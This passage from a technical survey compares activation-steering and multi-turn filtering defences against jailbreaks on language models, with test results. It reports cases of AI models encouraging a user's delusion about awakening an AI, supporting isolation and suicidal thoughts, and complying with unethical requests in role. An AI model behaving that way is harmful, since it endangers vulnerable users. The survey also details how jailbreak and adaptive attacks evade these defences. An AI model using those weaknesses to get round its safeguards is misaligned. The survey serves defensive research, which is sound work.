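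The theorem also differs slightly from the algorithm, because its path starts at the state where the method measured the barrier, while the algorithm starts from the previous token's state. In the worked example, at a strength of 0.01, the theorem describes a move from 3 to 2.98, whereas the algorithm produces 0.48 or 2.78. With a flat barrier, the algorithm's result is at least as safe as the proposed state if the previous state was too. If the previous state was less safe, the violation at hₜ may not shrink at all, as in the last row of the example. With a curved barrier, the gradient at hₜ may not reflect the barrier's shape near hₜ₋₁ well, because the activations at neighbouring tokens can be far apart.

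A transformer also computes a fresh activation for each new token, using that token and what attention retrieves about the earlier ones, rather than continuing from the corrected activation. The correction affects the next activation only indirectly, so the actual movement between activations may differ from the assumed one.

The size of this error can be carried through the mathematics. Lutkus and colleagues do so for Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles at a resting point. If the latent model's velocity is wrong by at most γ and the function's slope is at most L, their inequality acquires an extra term of at most Lγ. The same step for a barrier gives

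dB/dt ≥ −αB − Lγ.

The right-hand side is positive only when B is below −Lγ/α, so the guarantee weakens from B ≥ 0 to B ≥ −Lγ/α. At a correction strength of α = 0.01, B can fall as far as 100Lγ below zero. Weaker corrections are therefore more sensitive to errors in the dynamics. Tran and colleagues assume these errors are small but do not bound them.

Even a perfect guarantee about layer 20 would not extend to the text, so the practical case for BarrierSteer rests on its test results.

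### Comparison with six other defences

Tran and colleagues tested four models against nine fixed attacks on the 80 behaviours they had set aside. The seven baselines were the undefended model and six defences. Self-Reminder adds safety reminders to the prompt, and ReFT-r1 trains an edit along a single direction. The other four were circuit breakers (retrained on the same behaviours), activation addition, directional ablation and SaP. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

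| Defence | Gemma-2-9B | Ministral-8B | Llama2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 51.2 | 6.1 | 23.9 |
| Self-Reminder | 12.9 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 9.9 | 30.2 | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| Activation addition | 19.0 | 51.3 | 6.5 | 19.1 |
| Directional ablation | 13.6 | 51.8 | 3.2 | 17.0 |
| ReFT-r1 | 12.3 | 37.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| SaP | 8.0 | 23.9 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| BarrierSteer | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

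BarrierSteer had the lowest attack success rate on every model, often by a wide margin. A few of the rivals' averages are lower than their results for individual attacks imply (ReFT-r1's figures on Llama2 average 5.8%, not 3.4%), but correcting them would increase BarrierSteer's lead. On Ministral, one attack succeeded against BarrierSteer 6.5% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 14.5, which matches a success rate of 32.5% in one of five runs and zero in the other four. Retraining the barriers with a different random seed can evidently produce a much weaker defence.

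Activation addition was not a strong baseline. Tran and colleagues tested it only at strength 1, using the difference between the average activations of safe and unsafe answers as the vector, and it hardly changed anything on three of the models. Sheng and colleagues stopped nearly every attack by applying a refusal vector to all inputs, but this severely reduced usefulness. A fairer comparison would have tuned the vector's strength for each model. Self-Reminder, which only adds a few sentences to the prompt, also beat circuit breakers on three of the four models.

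The next table gives BarrierSteer's other results in percent. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the undefended model.

| Model | Adaptive attack success | Safe questions refused (XSTest) | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.0 | 32.0 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.6 | 21.0 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.6 | 43.4 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
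| Qwen2-1.5B | 24.8 | 29.4 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The most important result here is on Gemma, where BarrierSteer stopped every fixed attack but the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time. Tran and colleagues describe their adaptive results as competitive with or stronger than those of the other defences, a weaker claim than the fixed-attack results would support. They also say that near-zero success for fixed attacks should not be taken as absolute robustness.

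The paper gives the strength behind these figures as 0.01, but its own sweep of strengths shows that the results for Gemma, Ministral and Llama2 come from a strength of 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, slightly more than the 70% without a defence.

Directional ablation was the most damaging method on Gemma. It cut GSM8K accuracy from 74.22% to 49.51%, MMLU from 71.86% to 66.16%, and the score on an instruction-following test from 65.8 to 33.1. Setting one component to zero on every input evidently removed something the model uses for mathematics and following instructions. With BarrierSteer, Gemma scored within about a point of the undefended model on all three tests.

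On Qwen2-1.5B, BarrierSteer nearly halved GSM8K accuracy, although the paper's abstract claims that it "preserves model utility and performance". Accuracy fell to similar levels with SaP (12.6%), activation addition (12.4%) and ablation (13.1%). It is odd that four such different edits scored within a point of one another, and that BarrierSteer's score was nearly the same at strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Something common to all the edited runs, such as how the model was prompted or run during the test, may be responsible, but Tran and colleagues offer no explanation. Until the cause is known, the result is a reason to doubt the utility claim for this model, but only weak evidence against any one method.

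### What more strength buys

On Qwen2-1.5B, a higher strength did protect against the adaptive attack, but at a high price. All figures are percentages.

| Strength | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attack | Safe questions refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.66 | 24.80 | 29.44 | 55.65 | 12.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 12.67 | 60.13 | 50.24 | 12.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 1.33 | 69.73 | 43.59 | 10.69 |
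| 1 | 0.00 | 2.67 | 76.93 | 37.80 | 7.25 |

Fixed attacks almost never succeeded at the lowest of these strengths, so a developer who tested only those attacks would see no reason to raise the strength. Against the adaptive attack, raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the success rate from 57% to 25% and left refusals of safe questions almost unchanged. The success rate was lower still at every higher strength, but there the model refused more than half of the safe questions, and a model that refuses most questions would be expected to refuse most attacks too.

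Ministral's behaviour changed more abruptly. Between strengths of 0.1 and 0.2, refusals of safe questions rose from 21% to 68% and GSM8K accuracy fell from 63% to 10%, with large differences between runs. On Llama2, strengths from 0.1 upward held the adaptive attack's success rate to between 2% and 6%, and refusals of safe questions rose by only a few points. No single strength suits all four models.

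On Gemma, by contrast, adaptive attack success stayed between 53% and 73% at all seven strengths from 0.001 to 1, with no clear trend, while MMLU fell to 65% at the highest strength. The strength only affects states that the barriers flag. Since raising it a thousandfold did not clearly reduce attack success, the successful prompts most likely lead to states the barriers classify as safe. In that case, the weak point is the learned boundary, and a better correction rule would not help.

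The choice of merging rule also affected MMLU accuracy. With Top-2 at a strength of 1, Qwen2 refused about as many safe questions as with Log-Sum-Exp (74%) and resisted the adaptive attack about as well (3.2%), but its MMLU accuracy was 54% rather than 38%. At κ = 100 the merged barrier is almost equal to the most violated one, so merging alone should not make such a difference. The Top-2 scores for MMLU and fixed attacks are the same as in the first version of the paper, whose rule would stop at a flat boundary when the strength is 1. The revised rule can overshoot, as in the worked example, which might account for the lost accuracy. Nobody has compared the original and revised rules directly.

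### Using the barrier only as a trigger

BarrierSteer could work mainly because its barriers detect unsafe states, with the exact correction mattering very little. Tran and colleagues tested this on Gemma by keeping the learned barrier as a detector and applying a fixed edit whenever it fired, in place of BarrierSteer's own correction. The fixed edit was either the usual added vector or the usual ablation.

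| Method on Gemma-2-9B | Fixed attack success, applied always (%) | Applied only when the barrier fires (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | 19.0 | 18.2 |
| Directional ablation | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| BarrierSteer | – | 0.0 |

The undefended rate was 19.5%, so detecting when to steer barely helped. With the same detector, the barrier's own correction stopped every attack. This experiment is good evidence that the correction matters, and one of the few that hold detection constant while changing the edit.

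The test does not show which feature of the correction matters. Unlike the fixed vector, BarrierSteer computes its direction from the gradient at the current state, moves as far as the condition requires, and cancels the step that led to the unsafe state. The fixed vector was also ineffective when applied to every token, so adding a trigger was very unlikely to make it effective. A stronger vector with the same trigger might have done much better, perhaps while making the answers incoherent, but the test would not have detected incoherence because it measured only attack success.

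### Why SaP did worse in the retest

With SaP, the average attack success rate in the retest was much higher than Chen and colleagues had reported for Llama2 (6.88% versus 0.26%) and Ministral (23.91% versus 3.25%), but lower for Qwen2 (5.35% versus 11.81%).

The apparent improvement on Qwen2 comes from a change in the attacks used. The original nine included an adaptive attack that always succeeded on Qwen2, and the retest replaced it with a different method in its set of fixed attacks. Averaging only the eight attacks that both studies used gives a fairer comparison. The table shows success rates in percent without and with SaP.

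| Model | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.0 → 0.05 | 6.5 → 7.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 50.2 → 1.7 | 53.7 → 25.3 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 18.5 → 0.8 | 25.5 → 5.5 |

SaP did worse on all three models in the retest, and on Llama2 it gave no protection at all.

Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two studies split their data. Chen and colleagues split it by attack prompt, so the same harmful behaviour could appear in both training and test data, inside different prompts. The retest split it by behaviour, so SaP was tested on kinds of harmful request that were absent from its training data. If this explanation is right, the original figures partly measured how well SaP recognised familiar requests. BarrierSteer was trained on the same split as the retest and still kept fixed attacks below 1.5% on average, which suggests that its curved boundary generalises better.

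The settings also differed. Tran and colleagues gave the term that rewards moving deeper into the safe set a weight of 0.0001 on every model, whereas the original weight for Qwen2 was 5,000. They varied the penalty for remaining outside the safe set from 1 to 20 on Gemma, and attack success stayed between 8.0% and 8.5%. A stronger penalty would therefore probably not have made SaP much more effective on that model, but this test does not show how the much smaller weight affected Qwen2. Using each model's original settings and changing only how the data is divided would show how much of the gap the division explains.

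## Holding activations within their normal range

SaP and BarrierSteer learn their safe sets from answers that a judge has labelled safe or unsafe. Another approach is to record where activations lie while the model behaves normally and treat that range as the safe set. This needs no examples of harm, but it assumes that normal behaviour is safe and that harmful behaviour produces activations outside the normal range.

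### The Assistant Axis

A language model first learns to continue all sorts of text, including the words of many kinds of characters. Later training teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) for the direction in activation space that separates this default character from the others.

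They drew up a list of 275 roles, such as editor, jester, oracle and ghost, with five system prompts for each (instructions that the model reads before a conversation). Under every prompt the model answered the same 240 questions, which made 1,200 answers per role. A judge model discarded answers that did not express the role, and the average activation over the remaining answers became the role's vector. The same questions, asked with neutral instructions or none, gave a vector for the default Assistant. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages, computed separately at each layer:

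v = μ_default − μ_roles

Here μ_roles is the average over the roles the model played fully. A high v·h means the activation resembles the default Assistant. In the formulas below, v has length one.

Lu and colleagues also found the direction along which the role vectors differ most from one another, without using the default Assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards and tricksters to evaluators, analysts and consultants, and the default Assistant lay almost at the professional end. The direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was more than 0.71 at the middle layer, so the axis seems to reflect a real division in how the models represent characters, at least among the roles on the list.

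Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour as expected. When Lu and colleagues steered activations away from the Assistant end, the models more often invented human names and careers for themselves, and stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the Assistant end made the models less likely to comply with prompts that told them to play a harmful character. They usually gave a harmless answer on the same subject instead of refusing, so the axis does more than control refusal.

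### Persona drift

A model can also leave its default character when nobody is attacking it, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They simulated 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation and another language model playing the user. The activations stayed close to the Assistant's usual position in coding conversations, and mostly did in writing ones, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI.

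Where an answer fell on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, rather than on a slow slide over the conversation. A regression on the text of that message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. Ordinary tasks could also bring a model back. In one conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen complied with several unethical requests. After a series of practical how-to questions, its activations returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

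Lu and colleagues tested whether distance from the Assistant leads to harm by putting models into 275 roles and then asking harmful questions. The farther a model's first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often its next answer was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful answers were very rare near the Assistant end, but farther away their frequency depended on the character. For example, a demon gave harmful answers more often than an angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant. A safe set around the Assistant therefore excludes many harmless characters along with the harmful ones.

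### Raising a reading to a floor

Activation capping, the correction that Lu and colleagues propose, sets a minimum reading τ along the axis:

h′ = h − min(v·h − τ, 0) v

If the reading is 2 and the floor is 5, then v·h − τ is −3, and the formula adds 3 units along v. If the reading is 7, the minimum is zero and the activation does not change. This is projection onto a half-space, the same operation as in LiSeCo, but the threshold comes from the model's usual readings rather than from a classifier's estimate of harm.

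Despite its name, the method raises low readings but does not limit high ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) adapts the method to stop models from exploiting flaws in their tasks. It reserves "cap" for an upper limit and calls a lower limit a "floor". It uses a floor to make the model's reasoning mention its developer's written rules, which it would not otherwise do. This floor adds unusual content to the reasoning instead of restoring what is normal, so the formula alone does not make a method conservative.

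Lu and colleagues set the floor using readings from 912,000 samples in which the models acted as the default Assistant or as something else. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and ability. It was also close to the default Assistant's average reading. They seem to count percentiles from the Assistant end, because they describe the 1st as stricter than the 25th, and a stricter floor is a higher one. If so, about three-quarters of the samples fell below the chosen floor.

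That makes the floor tighter than the phrase "normal range" suggests. If ordinary Assistant readings are spread evenly around their average, about half of them lie below the floor, and capping changes those too, though mostly by small amounts because they are already close to the floor.

Capping one layer had little useful effect. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, with a separate axis and floor at each layer. Cheng and Amo Alonso also had to edit many layers for LiSeCo to work well.

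### What capping achieved

The main test used 1,100 combinations of a persona prompt and a harmful question, drawn from 44 categories of harm. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to these prompts at rates ranging from 65% to 89%, compared with at most 4.5% when given the questions alone. Capping reduced the number of harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60%. The summary on the *assistant axis* page of Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

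A 60% reduction from success rates of 65% to 89% would still leave between 26% and 35% of attacks successful. The prompts were also fixed in advance, and all relied on personas, the type of attack that the axis opposes most directly.

Lu and colleagues measured ability with four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for knowledge, GSM8K for mathematics and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Overall performance did not fall, and a few settings raised some scores slightly. However, they chose the layers and the floor using these same benchmarks and jailbreak prompts, so the reported results are probably somewhat optimistic. None of the four benchmarks covers fiction or role-play. Requests to write in a particular voice were among those that moved models away from the Assistant, so capping might make models worse at this legitimate task.

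Lu and colleagues also tested capping by replaying the user messages from harmful conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe that they were awakening an AI, and Qwen encouraged the belief. In others, Qwen and Llama supported emotionally vulnerable users in cutting themselves off from other people, and Llama eventually encouraged one user's suicidal thoughts. With capping, the models answered more cautiously and suggested contact with other people. There were only a few such cases, but nobody in them asked for dangerous information, so a defence trained to detect harmful requests could easily miss them.

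Capping along the direction of greatest variation among the roles prevented fewer harmful answers than capping along the Assistant Axis. The two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 at every layer, but they could still be up to 53 degrees apart. Lu and colleagues also note that they didn't test frontier models or models with reasoning turned on, so capping may work differently in current commercial systems.

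### The English floor in other languages

The normal range of activations may differ between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.74 across the other 30 languages, ranging from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish. Two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.97 and two Swahili runs had 0.89, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference. A language model translated all the prompts and no native speaker checked them, which may explain some of the rest.

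Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62, although its default state was closer to the English Assistant end than that of any other non-English language.

Yoo and colleagues then compared each language's average default state with the floor calibrated on English, over the eight layers that Lu and colleagues had capped. All 30 languages other than English lay below the floor, and those with less text on the web tended to lie farther below. The English cap would therefore alter the model's ordinary behaviour in all 30.

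The study measured these positions but did not apply the cap, so its effect on the answers is unknown. In languages with little web text, the default state was closer to the states in which the model gave harmful answers. The average distance along the English axis was 5.7% of the typical activation length, compared with 8.0% for languages with a lot of web text, though these averages cover only three and two languages, respectively. Raising the default state could make harmful answers less likely, but it could also make the text less natural.

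A low reading also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is less like an assistant, because a reading depends on the activation's length as well as its angle to the axis. The floor is a fixed number, but the typical length varies between languages. At the middle layer, the average length was 123 for Greek and 184 for Chinese, so at the same angle, a Greek activation of average length would have a reading a third lower than a Chinese one.

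The direction seems to transfer between languages better than the floor does. In nine languages, Yoo and colleagues combined a well-known persona jailbreak with harmful requests and steered the model by adding a vector. Strong steering toward the Assistant reduced the share of answers giving clearly harmful help from 51% to 23%. For steering toward the Assistant, a language's own axis worked better than the English axis by about 2 percentage points at most. A developer could perhaps keep the English direction and calibrate a separate floor for each language, although nobody has tested this.

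### A region where the model recognises harm

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes Activation Boundary Defense, which also holds activations within a typical range, but takes that range from harmful requests that the model refuses. "Safe" here means that the model recognises the request as harmful, whereas for Lu and colleagues it means that the model is behaving as it usually does, including when it answers harmless questions about topics such as cooking.

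Gao and colleagues first recorded activations from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, for 32,507 prompts: 20,000 harmless prompts, 8,556 plain harmful requests, and 3,951 jailbreaks made with seven attack methods. On two-dimensional maps of the activations, the plain harmful requests formed a cluster, and most of the jailbreaks lay outside it. The jailbreaks' shift away from the plain harmful requests was largest in the low and middle layers.

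Earlier studies disagreed about which layers jailbreaks affect, which Gao and colleagues attribute to small samples, often of about 100 prompts. On a two-dimensional map, harmless and harmful requests looked easy to separate with a straight line when there were 100 of each, but overlapped when there were 5,000. Groups that overlap in two dimensions may still be separate in the full 4,096-dimensional space. In other models, Xiong and colleagues could separate the two groups with a linear probe at almost every layer.

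To estimate the size of the safe region, Gao and colleagues shifted the activations of harmful requests in random directions, over larger and larger distances. The model refused more than 99% of the requests when their activations were unmodified, and fewer as the distance grew. At each layer, they took the distance at which refusals fell fastest as the approximate boundary. This distance was larger in deeper layers, but activation vectors also usually get longer there, so a shift of the same size has relatively less effect. It is therefore hard to conclude that the safe region expands.

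### Trimming extreme coordinates

The defence edits individual coordinates of the activation at the last token of the prompt. If x is a coordinate and μ is the average for that layer, the new value is

x′ = μ + α tanh(β(x − μ)).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x′ stays within α of the average. The table shows how far a coordinate lies from the average after the edit, for three choices of α and β.

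| Distance before | α = 1, β = 1 | α = 1, β = 0.5 | α = 2, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Gao and colleagues intend the formula to leave ordinary values almost unchanged and trim only extreme ones. Whether it does depends on the product αβ, because tanh(s) is approximately s near zero, so a small distance d becomes about αβd. The distance stays the same only if αβ = 1, as in the first and third settings. The second setting, which they used as the starting point for their search, halves small distances.

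An automatic search chooses the layers, α, β and the share of coordinates to edit. It maximises

0.8 × (refusal rate under attack) + 0.2 × (share of layers left unedited).

The search mostly selected low and middle layers, including layers 5 and 12 of the 32 layers in Vicuna-7B. The second term is an indirect way to protect the model's abilities, because the formula does not measure the quality of harmless answers.

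The paper reports an average success rate of more than 98% for the defence. The table shows the percentage of 50 harmful requests that each model refused without and with the defence.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| GCG | 4 → 100 | 50 → 100 |
| AutoDAN | 6 → 44 | 98 → 100 |
| PAIR | 30 → 76 | 72 → 92 |
| DeepInception | 10 → 58 | 74 → 100 |

The reported average matches the five Llama-2 results, which average 98.4%, but the Vicuna average is 75.6%. In a larger test on Vicuna, with 520 requests and six attacks, the average was 86.5%, including the case without an attack, but the result against AutoDAN was 20.8%. Gao and colleagues suggest that the method depends on the model's existing safety training, which Vicuna mostly lacks.

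An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". An apology followed by harmful instructions would count as a success for the defence, and harmless nonsense would count as a failure.

Activation Boundary Defense had little effect on ordinary use. On 1,000 everyday instructions, a judge model's average quality score for Vicuna went from 3.28 to 3.33 out of 5, and answers took almost no extra time. SafeDecoding, a rival defence that adjusts the probabilities of the next token, scored a similar 3.25 and protected Vicuna at least as well against every attack in the table. Activation Boundary Defense is easier to install because SafeDecoding needs a specially trained copy of the model.

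The formula also edits harmless prompts. If it moved them into a region where the model recognises harm, the model should start to refuse them, but the good quality scores show no sign of this. Gao and colleagues checked that all the edited jailbreaks ended up in a ball that contains 80% of the plain harmful requests, but they didn't report the same check for harmless prompts. Perhaps trimming extreme values works mainly by disrupting unusual text. The defence completely stopped GCG, which adds strings of odd characters to a request, but AutoDAN, which writes fluent prompts, often got through.

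### Basins that correct small errors

The model's own later layers also treat some activations as more normal than others. In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues measured this by following circles through activation space. Starting from an activation x and a perpendicular direction u of length one, the circle is

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where x̂ is x rescaled to length one. Every point on the circle has the same length as x. They passed these points through several layers and measured how fast the output moved as the angle θ changed. Where it moves slowly, the layers squeeze neighbouring points together, so small errors shrink. Where it moves quickly, the layers pull points apart.

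Activations from real text lay in slow regions, or basins. A circle through two real activations usually crossed a fast region between them, which acts as a barrier. Artificial activations with similar overall statistics also lay in slow regions, but two of them usually shared the same one, with no barrier between them. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly in all the models tested. An activation can therefore look normal by simple statistics even though later layers process it differently from a real one, so a normal value along one axis is fairly weak evidence that an activation is natural.

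The middle of a basin should be a more dependable endpoint for a correction than the boundary of a safe set, where projection stops. If a correction stops just short of a barrier, later layers may undo it, and if it goes too far, it may leave the intended basin on the other side.

Finlayson and colleagues tested a rule of this kind for switching Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each token, they moved the activation to the slowest point of the neighbouring basin, and usually left it alone if it was already in the Chinese one. On 10,000 tokens of general web text, they counted how often the model's most likely next token was still in another language:

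| How they chose the strength | Still not Chinese (%) |
|---|---|
| Same for every token, not tuned | 18.7 |
| Same for every token, tuned on examples | 8.2 |
| Set to reach the middle of the basin | 6.6 |
| Best possible strength for each token | 3.9 |

The rule's advantage over the tuned strength was smaller on Wikipedia text (10.6% versus 11.2%), which was the source of the tuning examples. The rule therefore helped most on unfamiliar text, where improvement matters for a safety method. The comparison covered only languages, not the basins for refusing and complying.

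### Following the curve of typical states

Nearly all the methods so far move activations to their endpoints in straight lines, but typical activations may lie along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. The days formed a loop in their usual order.

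They then moved the activation from one day to another, either along the curve or along a straight line. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the line from Tuesday to Friday would pass 0.22 units from the centre, far from all seven days. In the experiment, moving along the curve moved the model's answer through the days in order. Along the straight line, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbours, and halfway along, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

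Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the test with months, letters and ages. On average, the curved paths kept the model's output probabilities 2.8 times closer to those it produces without steering than straight paths did. They also searched, without using the fitted curve, for activations that would make the output change as smoothly as possible. The resulting paths followed the curve more closely than straight lines did. All of these tasks have a clear natural order, and none involves safety.

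The paper also describes a measure of distance that makes unusual regions expensive to cross. If p is the density of typical activations at some point, a short step of length s there has a cost of

s/√(αp + β),

where α and β are positive constants. Take a circle of radius 1 with p = 1 on the circle and p = 0 inside it, and set α = 1 and β = 0.01. Crossing straight between opposite points costs 2/√0.01 = 20, while going halfway round the circle costs about 3.1. By this measure, the longer path is much the shorter one.

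The straight and curved paths have the same endpoints, so the difference matters only for a correction that stops partway. Activation capping is such a correction, since it moves the activation in a straight line only until one reading reaches the floor, whatever the other coordinates are. It can therefore end in a state that the model never normally computes, like the projection from (3, 6) to (1, 6) in the earlier two-number example.

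Applying this to safety would mean finding the nearest state that is both acceptable and typical, preferably well inside a basin. That requires a good sample of typical states. If the sample contained only English, the correction might treat a normal Swahili answer as an error and move it toward English.

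## Barriers over whole conversations and generated text

The methods described so far check activations one at a time, but a user can lead a model toward harm over several messages, none of which looks harmful by itself. Ozmen and Majumdar point out in *PsychoPass* (2026) that current guardrails judge single turns, while these attacks develop over the whole conversation. Persona drift can cause similar problems without an attacker. Two methods apply barrier conditions to these longer processes without editing activations, one by filtering the user's messages and the other by filtering the model's next token.

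### A state for the conversation

Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, treat each exchange as one step of a dynamical system. A small embedding model, separate from the chat model, turns the user's message at turn k into a vector uₖ and the answer into a vector zₖ. A hidden state xₖ, made of 768 numbers, summarises the conversation so far. It starts at zero, and two small neural networks describe what happens next:

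xₖ = f(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

zₖ = g(xₖ, uₖ)

Training makes the predicted answer vectors match those of real answers, so the state must keep whatever in the earlier messages helps predict the next answer.

The state update uses only the user's messages. If the chat model writes something unexpected at turn 3, the state at turn 4 does not reflect it. A control engineer would normally correct an estimated state with new measurements, but Hu and colleagues instead assume that the same messages lead to consistent answers. But the filter needs no access to the chat model's weights or activations, so it also works with commercial models.

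### Predicting harm before the answer

For training, GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. A third network takes the previous state and the new message and estimates the probability of each score before the chat model answers. If these probabilities are p₁ to p₅, the safety predictor is

s(xₖ₋₁, uₖ) = p₅ − max(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄).

Here positive values mean unsafe, the opposite of the sign convention for robot barriers. Probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% give s = 0.05, so the filter would block this message even though the predictor assigns a 70% probability to a safe answer.

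The barrier itself looks at every message the user might plausibly send next:

φ(x) = max over u of s(x, u) + η

A state is safe if φ(x) is negative, and the threshold η ≥ 0 makes the safe set smaller. The definition excludes a conversation that has been harmless so far if one more plausible message would produce a harmful answer. Hu and colleagues prove that all answers stay safe if, at each turn, the current state is safe and every plausible message leads to another safe state.

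Nobody can list every plausible message, so the filter tests only the one the user sent and blocks it if s + η is zero or more. Hu and colleagues connect this test to the theorem by assuming that attackers always send the message with the worst predicted outcome. This assumption is strong, but the filter may not need it. Unlike a car that can no longer brake in time, a dialogue filter can always stop an attack at the last moment by blocking the next message, provided it recognises the message as harmful.

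Looking ahead still helps during training. One of the losses also applies the condition to the following turn, except near the end of a conversation. When Hu and colleagues left this loss out, the success rate of one attack on GPT-3.5 rose from 13.5% to 38.5%.

### Results and the cost in helpfulness

Hu and colleagues trained the barrier on attacks against GPT-3.5 and tested it with 200 other harmful requests. The three test attacks, ActorAttack, Crescendo and Opposite-day, each spread a request over several messages, with a default maximum of eight. The table gives percentages without and with the barrier, at η = 0.001.

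| Model | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | Safe questions refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.5 → 4.0 | 56.0 → 23.5 | 78.5 → 37.5 | 7.8 → 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | 60.0 → 3.5 | 56.5 → 26.0 | 72.5 → 32.5 | 0.4 → 2.6 |
| o1 | 51.0 → 9.0 | 44.5 → 28.0 | 53.0 → 21.0 | 3.9 → 5.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 → 4.0 | 21.5 → 12.0 | 9.5 → 4.5 | 5.2 → 7.4 |
| GPT-5 | 35.5 → 4.0 | 35.0 → 15.0 | 32.5 → 10.5 | 5.2 → 12.2 |
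| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.0 → 11.0 | 37.0 → 30.0 | 25.0 → 13.5 | 3.5 → 7.4 |

The barrier transfers to models not used in its training. The loss in performance looks small in this table, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell by 0.4 to 0.6 points out of 10 on the four older models.

Accuracy fell much more on general knowledge questions. GPT-4o's MMLU accuracy dropped from 87.0% to 62.7%, with blocked questions counted as wrong. All five models tested on MMLU lost between 28% and 30% of their correct answers. The losses are so similar because the filter's only input is the question, so it blocks the same questions for every model. It must have blocked more than a quarter of the MMLU questions. XSTest did not reveal this problem because it contains no ordinary exam questions.

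With η = 0, the same models lost only about 2% of their correct answers. Roughly a quarter of the exam questions therefore have a value of s between −0.001 and 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. This is probably because Hu and colleagues trained with η = 0, so the losses that enforce the barrier stop lowering s once it is below zero. Training with a wider margin might separate exam questions from attacks better.

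The next table compares the barrier with two other defences on Llama-3-8B. One adds safety instructions to the prompt, and the other trains the model to refuse the requests in the barrier's training data. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 45.0 | 40.5 | 66.0 |
| Safety prompt | 28.0 | 33.5 | 29.5 | 65.7 |
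| Training to refuse | 7.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 63.3 |
| Barrier, η = 0 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 31.0 | 64.5 |
| Barrier, η = 0.001 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 15.0 | 46.7 |

At a similar MMLU score, the barrier is safer than refusal training against one attack and less safe against the other two. It is safer against all three only at the threshold that lowers MMLU by 19 points. Hu and colleagues recommend η = 0.0005 as a compromise. On this model, the thresholds just below and above that value gave MMLU scores of 60% and 56%, and ActorAttack succeeded about 5% of the time.

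An independent test gave weaker results. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) ran the released barrier at η = 0 on Llama-3.1-8B against seven multi-turn attacks. Average attack success fell from 74.9% to 50.6%. The barrier cut one attack's success rate from 86.7% to 7.5%, but another's only from 98.3% to 87.4%. Compliance with harmless requests fell from 93.2% to 82.5% on one test and hardly changed on XSTest. Their own defence, which trains the model to reason about the user's intentions before each answer, reduced average attack success to 14.5%. It was trained on five of the seven attack methods, but it also did better than the barrier on the other two. A higher threshold would probably have helped the barrier, with the drawback already described.

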